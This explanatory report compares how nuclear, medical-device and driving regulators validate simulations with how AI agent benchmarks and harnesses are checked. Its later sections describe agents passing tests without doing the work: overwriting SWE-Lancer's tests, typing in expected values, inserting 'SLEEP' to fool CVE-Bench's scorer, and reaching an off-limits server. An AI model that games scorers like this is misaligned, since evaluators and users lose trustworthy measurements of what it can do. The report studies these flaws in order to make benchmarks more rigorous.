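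Companies also have to report errors they find later. Under 10 CFR 50.46, an error or change is significant if it alters the calculated peak cladding temperature by more than 50°F (about 28°C). The company must report it within 30 days and propose a schedule for redoing the analysis or taking other action. It must report smaller errors that affect the temperature at least once a year. If a correction pushes the result past a legal limit, the company has to propose immediate steps to bring the plant back into compliance.

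Under the eCFR text, a company adds up the sizes of small errors without regard to sign. Suppose one correction raises the calculated temperature by 30°F and another lowers it by 25°F. The net change is only 5°F, but the total for reporting is 55°F, so the company has to report within 30 days. This is sensible because a code with two sizeable errors deserves attention even if they nearly cancel for this accident.

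These deadlines apply only after someone has discovered an error, so the rule can't prompt a report about an effect that nobody knows is missing or whose size nobody has worked out.

### How approved codes aged

The NRC checks the companies' calculations with its own codes, which have also grown old. Taylor (1996), in *Thermal-Hydraulic Five-Year Research Plan*, told its commissioners that the basis for these codes was 20 to 30 years old. Programmers had developed it to analyse large pipe breaks, using software designs and numerical methods that were obsolete by 1996.

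By then, companies were proposing new passive reactor designs, such as Westinghouse's AP600, which use natural forces like gravity to move cooling water and rely much less on pumps. These forces are weak, and developers of codes for simulating water bursting out of a broken pipe had less reason to represent them accurately. Taylor wrote that passive designs, along with experience from operating plants, had shown that codes needed a wider range of capabilities.

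Developers had modified the codes as each need arose. The codes became slow, their results were hard to interpret, and users often had to step in during a run. Taylor proposed merging four codes into one over about five years, while keeping test facilities at three universities to supply new data. The NRC had also run experiments at several scales for the AP600. The memorandum accompanied a budget request, so the staff had some reason to stress the faults. They did not claim that the old codes gave wrong answers about large pipe breaks, and they expected the existing programme to keep meeting the agency's needs, though "in less than an optimum manner".

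A later case was more worrying because some older approved codes left out an effect that matters in the accident they were meant to simulate. Nuclear fuel conducts heat less well as the reactor uses it, which engineers call thermal conductivity degradation. Fission damages the fuel pellets and leaves new elements in them, so an older pellet is hotter in the middle than a new one producing the same power. If the cooling fails, that extra stored heat flows into the cladding.

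The omission became more serious as companies kept fuel in their reactors for longer. By the mid-1990s, according to the NRC, power reactors were getting twice as much energy from each tonne of fuel as expected when the loss-of-coolant rules were written. The agency began a research plan on heavily used fuel in 1998. It alerted the industry to this problem in October 2009 with Information Notice 2009-23, *Nuclear fuel thermal conductivity degradation*.

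According to the NRC, Westinghouse reported more than two years later, in December 2011, that the effect could raise one plant's peak cladding temperature in the worst loss-of-coolant accident by more than 100°F, over twice the threshold for a significant error. After an increase of that size, a plant with a calculated peak of 2,000°F could remain below the 2,200°F limit, but one at 2,120°F would exceed it. The agency warned that the corrected results for a number of plants might exceed the limit.

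In 2012, the NRC asked 11 plants for new analyses because of concerns about Westinghouse's "realistic" models, which estimate the most likely result and its uncertainty. These models use less pessimistic assumptions, so they have less margin to offset an effect they leave out. IEEE Spectrum's *NRC Asks Owners of 11 Westinghouse Fueled Nuclear Plants* reported that reactors might have to run at lower temperatures and produce less power, although a Westinghouse spokesperson said the public need not be concerned. The danger would arise only in an accident, and none had occurred.

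This case is probably the closest nuclear parallel to an outdated AI evaluation harness. The fuel had changed in a way that made an old simplification matter more, even though the codes could run as their programmers intended with all inputs within the accepted ranges. Neither freezing the code version nor checking the inputs would have revealed the problem, unless someone had already thought to limit the age of the fuel in the input check. Only comparisons with heavily used fuel could have shown it.

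The NRC now asks for continuing evidence in at least one related area. Some companies use codes that estimate the chance of a crack breaking a component, and cite the results when they ask to skip inspections. The NRC's draft guide *Preparing Probabilistic Fracture Mechanics Submittals* (2025) says these companies may need to monitor the plant to show that their analysis applies throughout the period their request covers. That seems wise, because skipping inspections removes some of the evidence that could prove the code wrong.

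Another check, review by the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), may be getting weaker. This expert body advises the NRC and had examined how thermal conductivity degradation affects older fuel codes. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) reports that a new rule limits the committee to reviews required by law and to safety issues that are "novel or noteworthy". The rule also ends the committee's three-yearly review of the agency's safety research. It takes effect in February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections. The agency can still ask for a particular study, but someone has to suspect a problem first, and that took a long time with fuel conductivity.

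### Reactors that water does not cool

The 2,200°F limit applies only to reactors that are cooled by ordinary water and hold uranium oxide fuel in cladding made of certain zirconium alloys. A reactor that dissolves its fuel in molten salt has no cladding, so the limit would be meaningless there. The general steps of the review plan, such as ranking phenomena and testing models over their full range, could still apply, but many of the codes and experiments behind the current approvals deal with water and steam.

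Since March 2026, companies have also been able to seek a licence for a commercial reactor of any technology through Part 53, a voluntary route described in *Navigating Nuclear* (Campbell, 2026). A company proposes its own risk measures and targets instead of meeting fixed limits such as 2,200°F. It supports them with a probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how likely different accidents are and how bad they would be, and is expected to cover the risks from new fuels and coolants. This avoids judging a new reactor by limits written for an old one, but the estimates still depend on simulations, often with less data behind them.

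Demonstration reactors could supply some of the missing data. Under a rule that the NRC completed in October 2026, companies can support a commercial application with evidence from reactors that the Department of Energy or the Department of War has authorised. They must identify any differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety (ExecutiveGov, *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data*). This is similar to the scaling problem, except that the evidence comes from a whole reactor instead of a test rig.

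A company that wants to replace an analysis method in its safety case usually needs the NRC's permission, unless the results are "conservative or essentially the same" or the agency has already approved the new method for that use. In July 2026, the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* proposed an optional alternative, 10 CFR 50.221, under which the agency would approve a company's programme for verifying and validating its methods and estimating their uncertainty. The company could then change a method covered by that programme without asking the NRC again, if the new version met the programme's criteria. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that the agency hopes to consider a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

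The NRC argues that the current rule discourages companies from adopting more accurate methods. It expects the change to help new types of reactor most, because their designers often begin with few experiments and will learn a lot once the reactors are running. The change would let them update their codes from operating data without a full review each time. The agency cites new guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration as a precedent, but does not think one generic programme could suit every reactor. Each method would need its own process, with more checking where the risk is higher.

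Without an outside reviewer looking at the new model, a company might follow an approved process carefully and still miss an important effect. But the fuel conductivity case weakens the argument for keeping the current system, because the NRC had approved codes that left out the effect. A programme that required companies to keep testing their codes against new data might have found the omission sooner, while one that only checked the quality of each update would probably have missed it too.

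The proposal would leave the 50°F reporting threshold in 10 CFR 50.46 unchanged. Existing water-cooled plants, and new ones of similar design, could choose to follow alternative rules, 10 CFR 50.46a, which would allow 60 days instead of 30 to report a significant error. For breaks up to a certain size, the alternative rules would also count an error as significant if it changed the calculated oxidation of the cladding by more than one percentage point, even if the peak temperature barely changed.

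## How do regulators of medical devices and automated driving judge simulations?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks for stronger evidence for a medical device simulation when relying on a wrong simulation could do more harm. It has no single limit like the 2,200°F one the NRC uses to judge reactor codes, because companies send it simulations of everything from metal implants to heart pumps.

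This approach comes from V&V 40, a standard that ASME published in 2018. Engineers use V&V 20 to measure a model's error, and V&V 40 to decide how much checking a particular decision requires. *Credibility Evidence for Computational Patient Models* explains that V&V 40 builds on existing test methods but does not give step-by-step instructions for them.

### How V&V 40 works

A company begins with the question of interest, the specific decision or concern that the simulation will help settle. *Assessing the credibility of computational modeling and simulation for medical devices*, by FDA scientist Pathmanathan (2024), gives the example of whether a device will resist fatigue fracture under the worst squeezing it is likely to undergo in the body. "Is the device safe?" would be too broad. The question should also be about the device or the patient, not the model.

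The company then states the context of use, which covers what it will simulate, how it will use the outputs, and what other evidence it will consider. For the fracture question, it might combine simulated stresses with fatigue tests on real devices.

The company next assesses model risk, the possibility that the simulation leads to a wrong decision that harms someone. Despite its name, model risk does not measure how likely the model is to be wrong. It combines model influence, which is how much the decision depends on the simulation compared with other evidence, and decision consequence, which is how bad a wrong decision would be. The company rates decision consequence from the question alone, without considering the model, and the FDA wants it to consider both the severity and the probability of harm.

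Goodin and Taskin (2026), in *Establishing the Credibility of Computational Models of Blood Pumps*, combine the two ratings in this grid, where 5 is the highest risk:

| Decision consequence | Low influence | Medium influence | High influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Medium | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Low | 1 | 2 | 3 |

A company can therefore move from 5 to 3 without improving its simulation, by adding enough laboratory or animal tests that the decision barely depends on the simulation. That is reasonable if the tests would catch the simulation's mistakes. The grid also gives a 3 both to a minor decision that rests entirely on a simulation and to a life-or-death decision that barely depends on one, which is harder to defend.

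The risk then sets the credibility goals. *Recommendations for finite element modelling of nickel-titanium stents* lists the 13 credibility factors in V&V 40, which include numerical error, user mistakes, the quality of the experiments, and their relevance to the context of use. Each factor has levels of increasing rigor. For the number of devices tested, the lowest level is a single sample, the middle level is several samples but too few for statistics, and the highest is a statistically relevant number. A medium-risk model would normally need at least the middle level.

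ASME's *V&V for Computational Modeling for Medical Devices*, slides from the committee that wrote the standard, contains an early draft of the ladder for comparing simulation with experiment. At the bottom, engineers compare the two results by eye. Higher up, they calculate the difference, then include the uncertainty in one of them. At the top they include the uncertainty in both, which is close to the V&V 20 calculation. The committee also advised companies that cannot carry out their plan to consider redefining the context of use, which changes the risk and therefore the goals.

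Finally, the company collects the evidence and judges whether it is adequate for that use. There is no formula for this step.

### One blood pump, two uses

Goodin and Taskin summarise a published example that follows one simulated pump through two uses. The pump spins blood outwards with a rotor, and the concern is haemolysis, in which the forces in the flow tear red blood cells open. A common way to estimate the damage is

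$$D = A\,\tau^{\beta}\,t^{\alpha}$$

where $D$ is the fraction of the blood's haemoglobin that leaks out, $\tau$ is the shear stress on the cells and $t$ is how long they experience it. $A$, $\beta$ and $\alpha$ come from fitting experiments, and published values vary. Errors in the flow can grow on their way through this formula. If $\beta$ were 2, for instance, overestimating the stress by 10% would overestimate the damage by 21%. Engineers also usually have to adjust the constants to match laboratory measurements, so a good match may be partly calibration, which Roache would not count as validation.

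In one use, the pump supports a patient during heart surgery. Engineers use the simulation mostly to choose where to test. It predicts which two combinations of flow and speed are likely to damage the most blood, and the engineers then measure the damage in real blood at those settings and at one low-flow setting. The simulation could miss the worst setting, but the decision also rests on measured damage.

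In the other use, the same pump is an implant that assists the heart for a short time, at flows from 2 to 6 litres a minute and speeds from 2,500 to 3,500 revolutions a minute. Here the engineers also use the simulation to predict blood damage at two more extreme settings where they have no blood tests, so its influence is high. The consequence is also high, because a patient whose implant destroys too many blood cells may need surgery or a replacement pump. Together, these ratings give a model risk of 5.

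For a risk that high, the engineers had to check the simulation extensively. They tested the damage formula's code against published benchmarks and estimated the numerical error in the flow and the predicted damage. In the laboratory, they tracked particles in a blood-like fluid to measure its velocity, and ran pig or human blood through the pump. They repeated both experiments five times at each setting. They also ran blood through an approved heart pump and used the resulting blood damage as the acceptable limit. Then they randomly varied the simulation's inputs within their uncertainties to see how much the prediction changed.

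The published haemolysis results are hypothetical, but they show how the judgement works. At one of the three tested settings, the damage was acceptable even after allowing for uncertainty. At the other two, uncertainty in both the measurements and the simulation meant the true damage might exceed the limit. One of the two untested settings looked acceptable if the simulation's error there was similar to its error at the first tested setting. The other had too little evidence to judge. The simulation was therefore not credible across the pump's whole range, and the company would need further evidence, such as animal tests or a comparison with a pump already on the market.

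The untested setting that passed deserves some caution, because its approval assumes that the error stays the same where nobody has measured it. V&V 40 makes this assumption explicit, but it may still be false. The nozzle data from Roy and Oberkampf showed how wrong such an assumption can be.

In Goodin and Taskin's other case, engineers simulated a heart with a pump attached to find speeds that would deliver enough blood and still let the aortic valve open. The consequence was equally high, but they rated the model's influence as low because animal tests and clinical trials would follow, which gave a medium risk of 3. The model agreed best with experiments in the middle of the range and worst at high pump speed. That agreement was good enough for medium risk, but a model used directly for safety decisions would need the highest ratings.

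A low rating like this one depends on the design of the later tests. If the animal tests use only the speeds the simulation recommended, they may never show that a different speed would have been safer. The simulation would then have had more influence than its rating suggests.

### What the FDA added in 2023

FDA's final guidance, *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023), keeps the question of interest, context of use and model risk from the V&V 40 standard. A company can follow the guidance by following the standard. The main addition is a wider choice of evidence.

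V&V 40 implicitly assumes that engineers will validate a model with controlled laboratory tests. Such tests work for a question such as how much a metal implant heats up in an MRI scanner, where measuring the damage in patients would be very difficult. They work much less well for software that models an individual patient's body to help a doctor choose a treatment, because the laboratory has no copy of the patient. The FDA therefore describes eight kinds of evidence, including animal and clinical data. For a "virtual cohort" of simulated patients, a company can compare the whole group with data from a real population, even if it can't check each simulated patient. The FDA also counts successful calibration as evidence, though often only as a supplement to validation.

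The FDA does not prescribe which kinds of evidence a company must supply, but it recommends some evidence that the code is correct, some estimate of numerical error, and some comparison with the real world. Before doing the work, the company explains why the planned evidence would be enough, and the FDA encourages it to ask for feedback at that point. Afterwards, the company explains why the evidence it obtained is enough and addresses any goals it missed.

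The guidance covers models built from scientific principles, such as the laws of motion. It excludes standalone machine-learning and statistical models, which learn patterns from data. Many newer products combine both kinds. FDA staff addressed these products in a webinar with the same title as the guidance, *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2024). They recommended separating the parts as far as possible, applying the guidance to the physics-based part and using other FDA resources for the rest. This approach does not assess how the parts interact, which the NRC checks with integral tests.

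One participant asked whether a company could get a device in the highest risk class approved using simulation alone. An FDA reviewer answered that it was possible in theory but "a hard road to travel", because both influence and consequence would be near their maximum.

### AI models in drug decisions

The FDA covers machine-learning models used as evidence about drugs in a separate document, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025). The agency published it as a draft in January 2025 and has apparently not finalised it. IntuitionLabs' *FDA AI Credibility Assessment in Drug Development* (2026), a company's guide updated in October 2026, still describes it as a draft with nonbinding recommendations. Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, reported in July that turnover among senior officials had made the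 pace of the agency's AI plans uncertain. The FDA and the European Medicines Agency released ten joint principles for AI in drug development in January 2026, according to an FDA (2026) bulletin.

The draft has seven steps, and the FDA acknowledges that the first three come from V&V 40. The draft applies these three to AI in two hypothetical examples. In one, a drug sometimes causes a life-threatening reaction, and an AI model alone decides which trial participants can go home after a dose instead of staying in hospital for 24 hours. Influence and consequence are both high, so the model risk is high. In the other, an AI system checks from images whether vials contain the right volume of a drug. A wrong volume could lead to medication errors, so the consequence is high. But the manufacturer also measures a sample from every batch, which makes the influence low and the risk medium.

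If the evidence is too weak, the company can collect more, change the model, add safeguards, or reduce the model's influence by bringing in other evidence. It can also narrow the context of use or abandon the model.

The draft goes further than the 2023 guidance on what happens after a model is first assessed. An AI model's performance can change because the data it receives no longer resemble the data it learned from, which the FDA calls data drift. For instance, a new supplier's glass could change how vials look to the camera, even though the model is the same. Some models also change themselves as they run. The FDA therefore wants manufacturers to keep monitoring performance, and to write down in advance which measures they will track, how often, and what will trigger a retest. After a significant change, they may have to retrain the model and repeat part of the original assessment. They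 must report some changes to the agency, but can get its agreement in advance to make others without submitting them first.

This protects against ageing better than the NRC's 50°F rule, which applies only after someone has found an error. But monitoring catches only what the chosen measures can detect. The manufacturer can check the vial system well because it keeps measuring real vials. The hospital model is harder to monitor because a dangerous reaction may be too rare to reveal a decline quickly.

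The FDA is now considering something similar for medical devices that use generative AI. *FDA In Flux* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Mintz, describes an August 2026 discussion paper in which the agency doubts that anyone can exhaustively test a device with such open-ended inputs and outputs. The agency suggests testing these devices more like hospitals assess clinicians, with benchmarks of knowledge and safety followed by confirmation in realistic clinical conditions. It might also accept more uncertainty before sale in exchange for more monitoring afterwards, including periodic repeats of the benchmarks. The agency is seeking comment on these proposals.

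### Simulating a car that drives itself

A simulated road test usually runs the real driving software, which is itself an AI system, while other programs imitate the road, the traffic, the car's motion and the signals from its cameras and other sensors. Regulators call the whole set a virtual toolchain. Manufacturers need it because many dangerous situations are too rare to wait for on public roads and too risky to stage.

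UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020 for systems that keep a car in its lane, allowed simulation for situations that are hard to create on a track or road. The manufacturer had to show that the simulation tool was valid for that situation and that its results matched physical tests. EU Regulation 2022/1426, which covers the approval of fully automated vehicles, has much more detailed requirements. They closely resemble the UN's guidelines for validating automated driving systems.

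Under the EU rules, the manufacturer has to document the toolchain's purpose, assumptions, known limits and sources of uncertainty. It also has to assess how critical the toolchain is, based on how severe the harm from an error could be and how strongly the simulated results influence the safety assessment. These are essentially the two parts of model risk in V&V 40. The manufacturer then verifies the code and the calculations, and finds out which inputs affect the results most.

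To validate a simulation, the manufacturer runs the same situations in simulation and in physical tests, then compares the results using measures and thresholds it chose and justified. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car on a test track stops 2.0 metres from a dummy pedestrian, and the simulated car stops 2.3 metres away. If the threshold is half a metre, the simulation passes. But the simulated car may have detected the pedestrian half a second late, travelling about 7 metres further at 50 km/h, and then made up the distance by braking unrealistically hard. On a wet road, where hard braking is impossible, the two errors might no longer cancel. Comparing the moment of detection and the braking force as well as the final distance would expose the problem, as the NRC's requirement to compare every important variable does for reactor codes.

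The manufacturer must also estimate how uncertain the simulated results are, separating natural variation from lack of knowledge, and use the estimate to set safety margins. It must keep every version of the toolchain used to produce evidence for approval, and be able to trace each result to the version that produced it. The authority's technical experts can audit the documents or run their own physical tests.

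The UN has since been working on a broader regulation for automated driving systems. In January 2026, its working party on automated vehicles approved a draft and sent it to the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations for a vote planned for June. Under the draft, the manufacturer provides a safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe. The draft combines this with audits, track and road tests, and monitoring of vehicles in use.

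Tracking toolchain versions does not fully solve the problem, because the driving software being tested can also change. A manufacturer might validate its simulation with software that relies mainly on laser sensors, then release an update that relies more on cameras. Slightly unrealistic reflections in the simulated images, which made no difference before, could now change how the car drives, even though the toolchain is still the version that passed. A similar problem arose when reactor fuel stayed in use for longer, but driving software can change far faster than fuel. A careful manufacturer would repeat some of the physical comparisons after any update that changes which inputs the software relies on.

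### Who decides what is accurate enough?

In medical devices and automated driving, the company usually proposes how accurate its simulation must be, and the regulator decides whether to accept the proposal. If a device company asks, the FDA can comment on its target before any tests. An EU manufacturer has to record its thresholds and defend them to the approval authority.

The two schemes differ more on when to revalidate. A device simulation usually supports one submission, so it mainly needs revalidating when the question or context of use changes. A driving toolchain is used across many releases, and a new release or a new kind of road can call for new evidence. The FDA's draft for AI in drug decisions comes closest to setting in advance when to revalidate, because the manufacturer has to specify this before anything goes wrong.

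Critics can fairly object that this process leaves a great deal to the applicant, who chooses the question, rates the risk, sets the goals and then argues that the evidence is sufficient. A company that wants a cheap approval has a reason to rate its model's influence as low. FDA scientists openly acknowledge the role of judgement. Pathmanathan calls the final decision on adequacy "subjective", and another FDA scientist told the webinar that V&V 40 has no way to quantify a model's credibility. *Use of the FDA nozzle model to illustrate validation techniques* makes the same complaint and argues that even rigorous error estimates often leave the last step subjective.

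A single accuracy target for every device would be too strict for some uses and too lax for others, so someone has to judge how accurate each simulation must be. It is better to have that judgement in writing, where a regulator can challenge it. Companies that agree on a plan with the FDA before seeing their results also have less room to change the target afterwards.

The nozzle paper suggests making the judgement less arbitrary by comparing the simulation's error with how far the simulated result is from a dangerous level, much as the NRC compares uncertainty with margin. For instance, a disagreement of 15 pascals between simulation and experiment would matter little if the simulated stress were 80 pascals below the level that breaks blood cells, but could hide real damage if it were only 10 below. This comparison takes one important choice away from the applicant.

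But it requires a known threshold for harm, which many questions don't have. For those, the strength of the reply depends on how well the regulator can spot a weak argument, and companies don't have to ask the FDA for early feedback. The risk rating probably deserves the closest scrutiny, because a company that gets a low rating accepted faces a lower standard for everything that follows.

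## How is an AI evaluation harness checked before its scores are trusted?

An evaluator can give a harness any submission, including ones whose correct score they already know, so a harness is much easier to verify than reactor simulation code. Validation is harder because it requires finding out how AI systems perform outside the test.

### Agents with a known score

The simplest check is to run an agent that does nothing and confirm that it scores zero. τ-bench, a test of AI customer service, fails this check. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that an agent returning empty replies scored 38% on the airline tasks, while an agent built on GPT-4o scored 35%. The designers had deliberately made 38% of those tasks impossible, such as a request to change a ticket that can't be changed. The scorer counts such a task as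 solved if the booking database stays the same, so an agent that does nothing passes.

Leaving the database alone is the right outcome here, but the scorer gives the same credit to a system that looked up the ticket rules and refused as to one that crashed at the start. Designers could fix this by also checking what the agent told the customer. They could at least publish the do-nothing score next to the others, since 45% is much less impressive when an empty reply gets 38%.

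Evaluators also run a reference solution, normally one the task's author wrote, and confirm that it passes. The documentation for Harbor, a library for running agent benchmarks, describes an "Oracle agent" that does this automatically. If the reference solution fails, something is wrong with the solution, the environment or the scorer, and an AI system's failure on that task is weak evidence about its ability.

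*CFAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark of finance work for construction companies, reports both checks. The do-nothing agent scored 0 on all forty tasks, and the reference solutions scored 1.0. The evaluators also replayed reference solutions five times, and they passed every time, which suggests the environment behaves consistently.

A passing reference solution shows only that the scorer accepts one correct answer. Shi and colleagues found a task in SWE-bench Pro whose tests check for particular labels and log messages that aren't in the instructions. In another benchmark, where the task is to rewrite a program in Rust, the scorer rejects correct translations if their functions don't match the author's version. The author's reference solution presumably passes in both cases.

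### Testing the scorer on right and wrong answers

Evaluators therefore need to test the scorer on other answers too. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) proposes controls in which the scorer must fail an agent that reports the right result without carrying out the required actions, and pass a correct answer with an accepted alternative spelling. The scorer must also give the same verdict when it scores the same run twice, and the order in which it scores runs must not change its verdicts.

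The audit behind these rules found a scorer that computed the correct final state by running the reference solution in the agent's environment and never undid the changes. A harness that called this scorer after the agent's session ended would evaluate the reference solution's work instead of the agent's. Testing the harness with the reference solution could not reveal this fault, because the scorer would be comparing that solution with itself, but testing it with an agent that does nothing would, because that agent would pass.

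ComtradeBench asks an agent to collect trade records from an unreliable data service, remove duplicates and submit the result. Two leading models, Kimi and Claude, both scored 97.5 out of 100, but a fixed script with no AI model scored 96.8. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) traces this to two faults. The scaffold retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the records, which left the model very little to do. The scorer checked the form of the submission but never compared the records with the true ones. Invented records scored 0.987, the same as correct ones, and an empty file with a tidy log scored 0.648.

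Correcting only the scorer left every model tied, because the scaffold was still doing the models' job. With both the scorer and the scaffold fixed, eight models' scores ranged from 0.974 for Claude Fable 5 to 0 for two open models. Some of the zeros may reflect trouble writing out a long list of records, which the repaired version also requires. Unlike a do-nothing agent, a simple script can reveal that a scaffold is doing the model's job, and it costs almost nothing to run.

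Some scorers rely on a normal program exit, which is a weak sign of success. In *Harness Leverage Across Model Size*, Wang and Huang (2026) ran small models in five harnesses and found that 127 of 357 runs produced none of the required files. The program still exited normally in 85 of those runs, so a scorer that relied on a normal exit would have counted them as successes.

When answers vary too much for fixed tests, evaluators often use another AI model as the judge. These judges need to be checked against human verdicts. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) cites an analysis of 9,876 customer-service runs in which AI judges identified failed runs with an AUROC of at most 0.65. AUROC measures how often a judge would rank a random failed run as more suspect than a random successful one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

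Checking matters most on the hardest tasks, because a benchmark designer who keeps the tasks that AI systems fail will also collect many broken ones. When Shi and colleagues looked for difficult tasks across more than 30 benchmarks, human reviewers rejected roughly a third of the hardest candidates as broken. On four of these, the software that connected the benchmark to Harbor never triggered the events that the scorer was waiting for, so every attempt timed out. The team had already reviewed its connecting software in three stages and compared its scores with those from the original benchmarks.

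Terminal-Bench's *Harbor Index* describes how the team audited the last 100 candidate tasks. An AI model read each attempt, the tests and the reference solution, then judged whether the pass or fail was correct. Agents passed one task by typing in the expected value, because the scorer never checked whether the calculation had run.

### Leaked answers and failing services

Even when the scorer works correctly, an agent can copy the answer from elsewhere in the harness. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) report that a scaffold in τ-bench's official code included real test tasks among its worked examples. They discovered this only after paying for the runs, when an AI tool searched the transcripts, and they had to discard the results. *HealthAgentBench* (2026) describes a cheaper approach. Before accepting a task, its designers run several leading agents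 on it and read the transcripts for leaked scoring scripts and ambiguous instructions.

Failing services cause the opposite error, because their faults are counted against the model. Epoch AI ran the same open models through different hosting companies. Some refused requests because of rate limits, some returned empty or shortened replies, and others had lower output limits than they advertised. Epoch AI deliberately counted these errors as wrong answers to measure their effect, although it normally repeats such runs before publishing a score. It found that hosts were noticeably worse at serving a newer model than an established one, which matters because people most want scores when a model has just come out.

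The interface that connects a model to the harness can affect its score. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reported a 23-point difference on τ-bench between its own interface and the standard one, according to Epoch AI. This is a company's figure for its own product, but an evaluator can easily check for such a gap by running a few tasks through both interfaces.

Kapoor and colleagues found at least one obstacle, such as a crashed browser or a missing file, in roughly 40% of failed tasks on three benchmarks. Agents can often recover from an obstacle, so the harness may have caused a smaller share of the failures. Evaluators should still read some failed transcripts before attributing a low score to a lack of ability.

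### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

After studying 17 widely used benchmarks, Zhu and colleagues turned many of these checks into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which covers two kinds of validity. Task validity requires that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. The impossible tickets in τ-bench violate this requirement, because an agent can pass without knowing any ticket rules. Outcome validity requires that a positive result from the scorer means the agent succeeded. Incomplete tests violate it when they pass a software patch that doesn't fix the bug.

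They applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten had weaknesses in how they reported results. Besides τ-bench, these were some of the clearest cases:

| Benchmark | Fault | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer (paid software jobs) | Agents can overwrite the tests | 100% possible with no task solved |
| KernelBench (code for graphics chips) | Tests vary the numbers but not their arrangement in memory | About 31 points too high |
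| WebArena (using websites) | Loose text matching and an unchecked AI judge | 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | Real websites changed after release | 28 points too low for one agent on the browser tasks |

In SWE-Lancer, a password protected the file containing the tests, but an agent could replace the contents with a test that always passes without needing the password. An agent could score 100% this way, though that figure is not a result from a real system. A harness can also decay without tampering. In OSWorld, 13 of its 46 browser tasks broke when websites changed their layout or addresses.

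The count of seven out of ten is a poor guide to the size of the errors, because it treats the few points in WebArena the same as the 100% in SWE-Lancer. The assessment also dates from 2025, and designers may have fixed some of these faults since. But these were popular benchmarks, and AI companies cite many of them when they release models, so other evaluators would be unwise to adopt a benchmark without checking it.

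Zhu and colleagues also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, a test of whether AI agents can attack websites. In one attack, an intruder makes a database pause whenever a guess is right, then works out its contents by timing the replies. The scorer only checked for the word SLEEP in the database's log, so agents could pass by putting that word anywhere in a query, which had inflated performance by 32.5%. Mock runs also showed that agents could directly reach a server that was meant to be off limits, because it was on the same network. Closing that route lowered success rates by 10%.

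### How far the harness moves a score

A harness can pass all of these checks and still favour some models. Epoch AI found differences of 11 and 15 points between scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified, even though the harnesses were working. To learn how much of a score is due to the model, evaluators have to vary the model and the harness separately.

Kapoor and colleagues compared scaffolds on a large scale with the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which covers 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks. A specialised scaffold outscored a general one in 9 of 12 comparisons on a test of reproducing scientific papers, and in 11 of 12 on a small version of SWE-bench Verified. The best scaffold also depended on the model. On a web-browsing benchmark, Claude models did better with BrowserUse, while OpenAI's models did better with SeeAct.

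Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, used a later and larger set of HAL results to estimate how well a benchmark ranks models. Their measure of reliability runs from 0 to 1:

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{V_M}{V_M + \dfrac{V_T}{n_T} + \dfrac{V_H}{n_H} + \dfrac{V_R}{n_T n_H}}$$

$V_M$ is the variation from lasting differences between models. $V_T$ comes from models suiting particular tasks, $V_H$ comes from models suiting particular scaffolds, and $V_R$ is the remaining variation. The evaluator uses $n_T$ tasks and $n_H$ scaffolds. Adding tasks shrinks the $V_T$ and $V_R$ terms but doesn't change $V_H/n_H$. In a hypothetical case where $V_H$ were as large as $V_M$, reliability with two scaffolds could not exceed $1/(1 + 0.5)$, or 0.67, even with unlimited tasks. Four scaffolds would raise that limit to 0.8.

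HAL's results follow this pattern. Its benchmarks ranked complete systems, each a particular model in a particular scaffold, with a reliability of 0.935 to 0.994. For ranking the models themselves, reliability ranged from 0.148 to 0.841, and unlimited extra tasks would have added at most 0.10. The exact figures are uncertain because most of the benchmarks had only two or three scaffolds and many combinations were missing. On the web-browsing benchmark, for example, the estimated agreement between scaffolds was 0.15, with a 95% interval from almost 0 to 0.58.

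Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, compared six harnesses. They ran five recent models in each of four of them, which leaves no missing combinations there, and tested Codex and Claude Code only with a model from the same developer. These are the results in the four shared harnesses for two of the models, on 63 difficult command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4:

| Harness | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra | Claude's lead |
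|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 57.1% | 49.2% | +7.9 |
| openJiuwen | 41.3% | 54.0% | −12.7 |
| DeepSeek Harness | 34.9% | 52.4% | −17.5 |
| PI | 30.2% | 60.3% | −30.2 |

Each score comes from one run per task, so chance affects it considerably. If we treat the two models' results as independent, the standard error of each gap is about 9 points. Claude's lead in OpenHands could easily be due to chance, but GPT's lead in PI almost certainly isn't. The gap shifts by 38 points between those two harnesses, about three times the shift's standard error of 12, so the harness clearly changed the comparison, though it's uncertain whether Claude is really ahead in any harness.

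The transcripts suggest some reasons. PI sets no time limit on commands, and 34 of its runs on two of the benchmarks got stuck waiting for a command that never finished. GPT does well with PI partly because it sets its own limits on most commands. OpenHands stops an agent that keeps repeating the same failed action, which ended 55 runs. In 48 of those runs, Kimi K3 kept sending an edit command with a required part missing. Both designs are sensible for models with certain habits.

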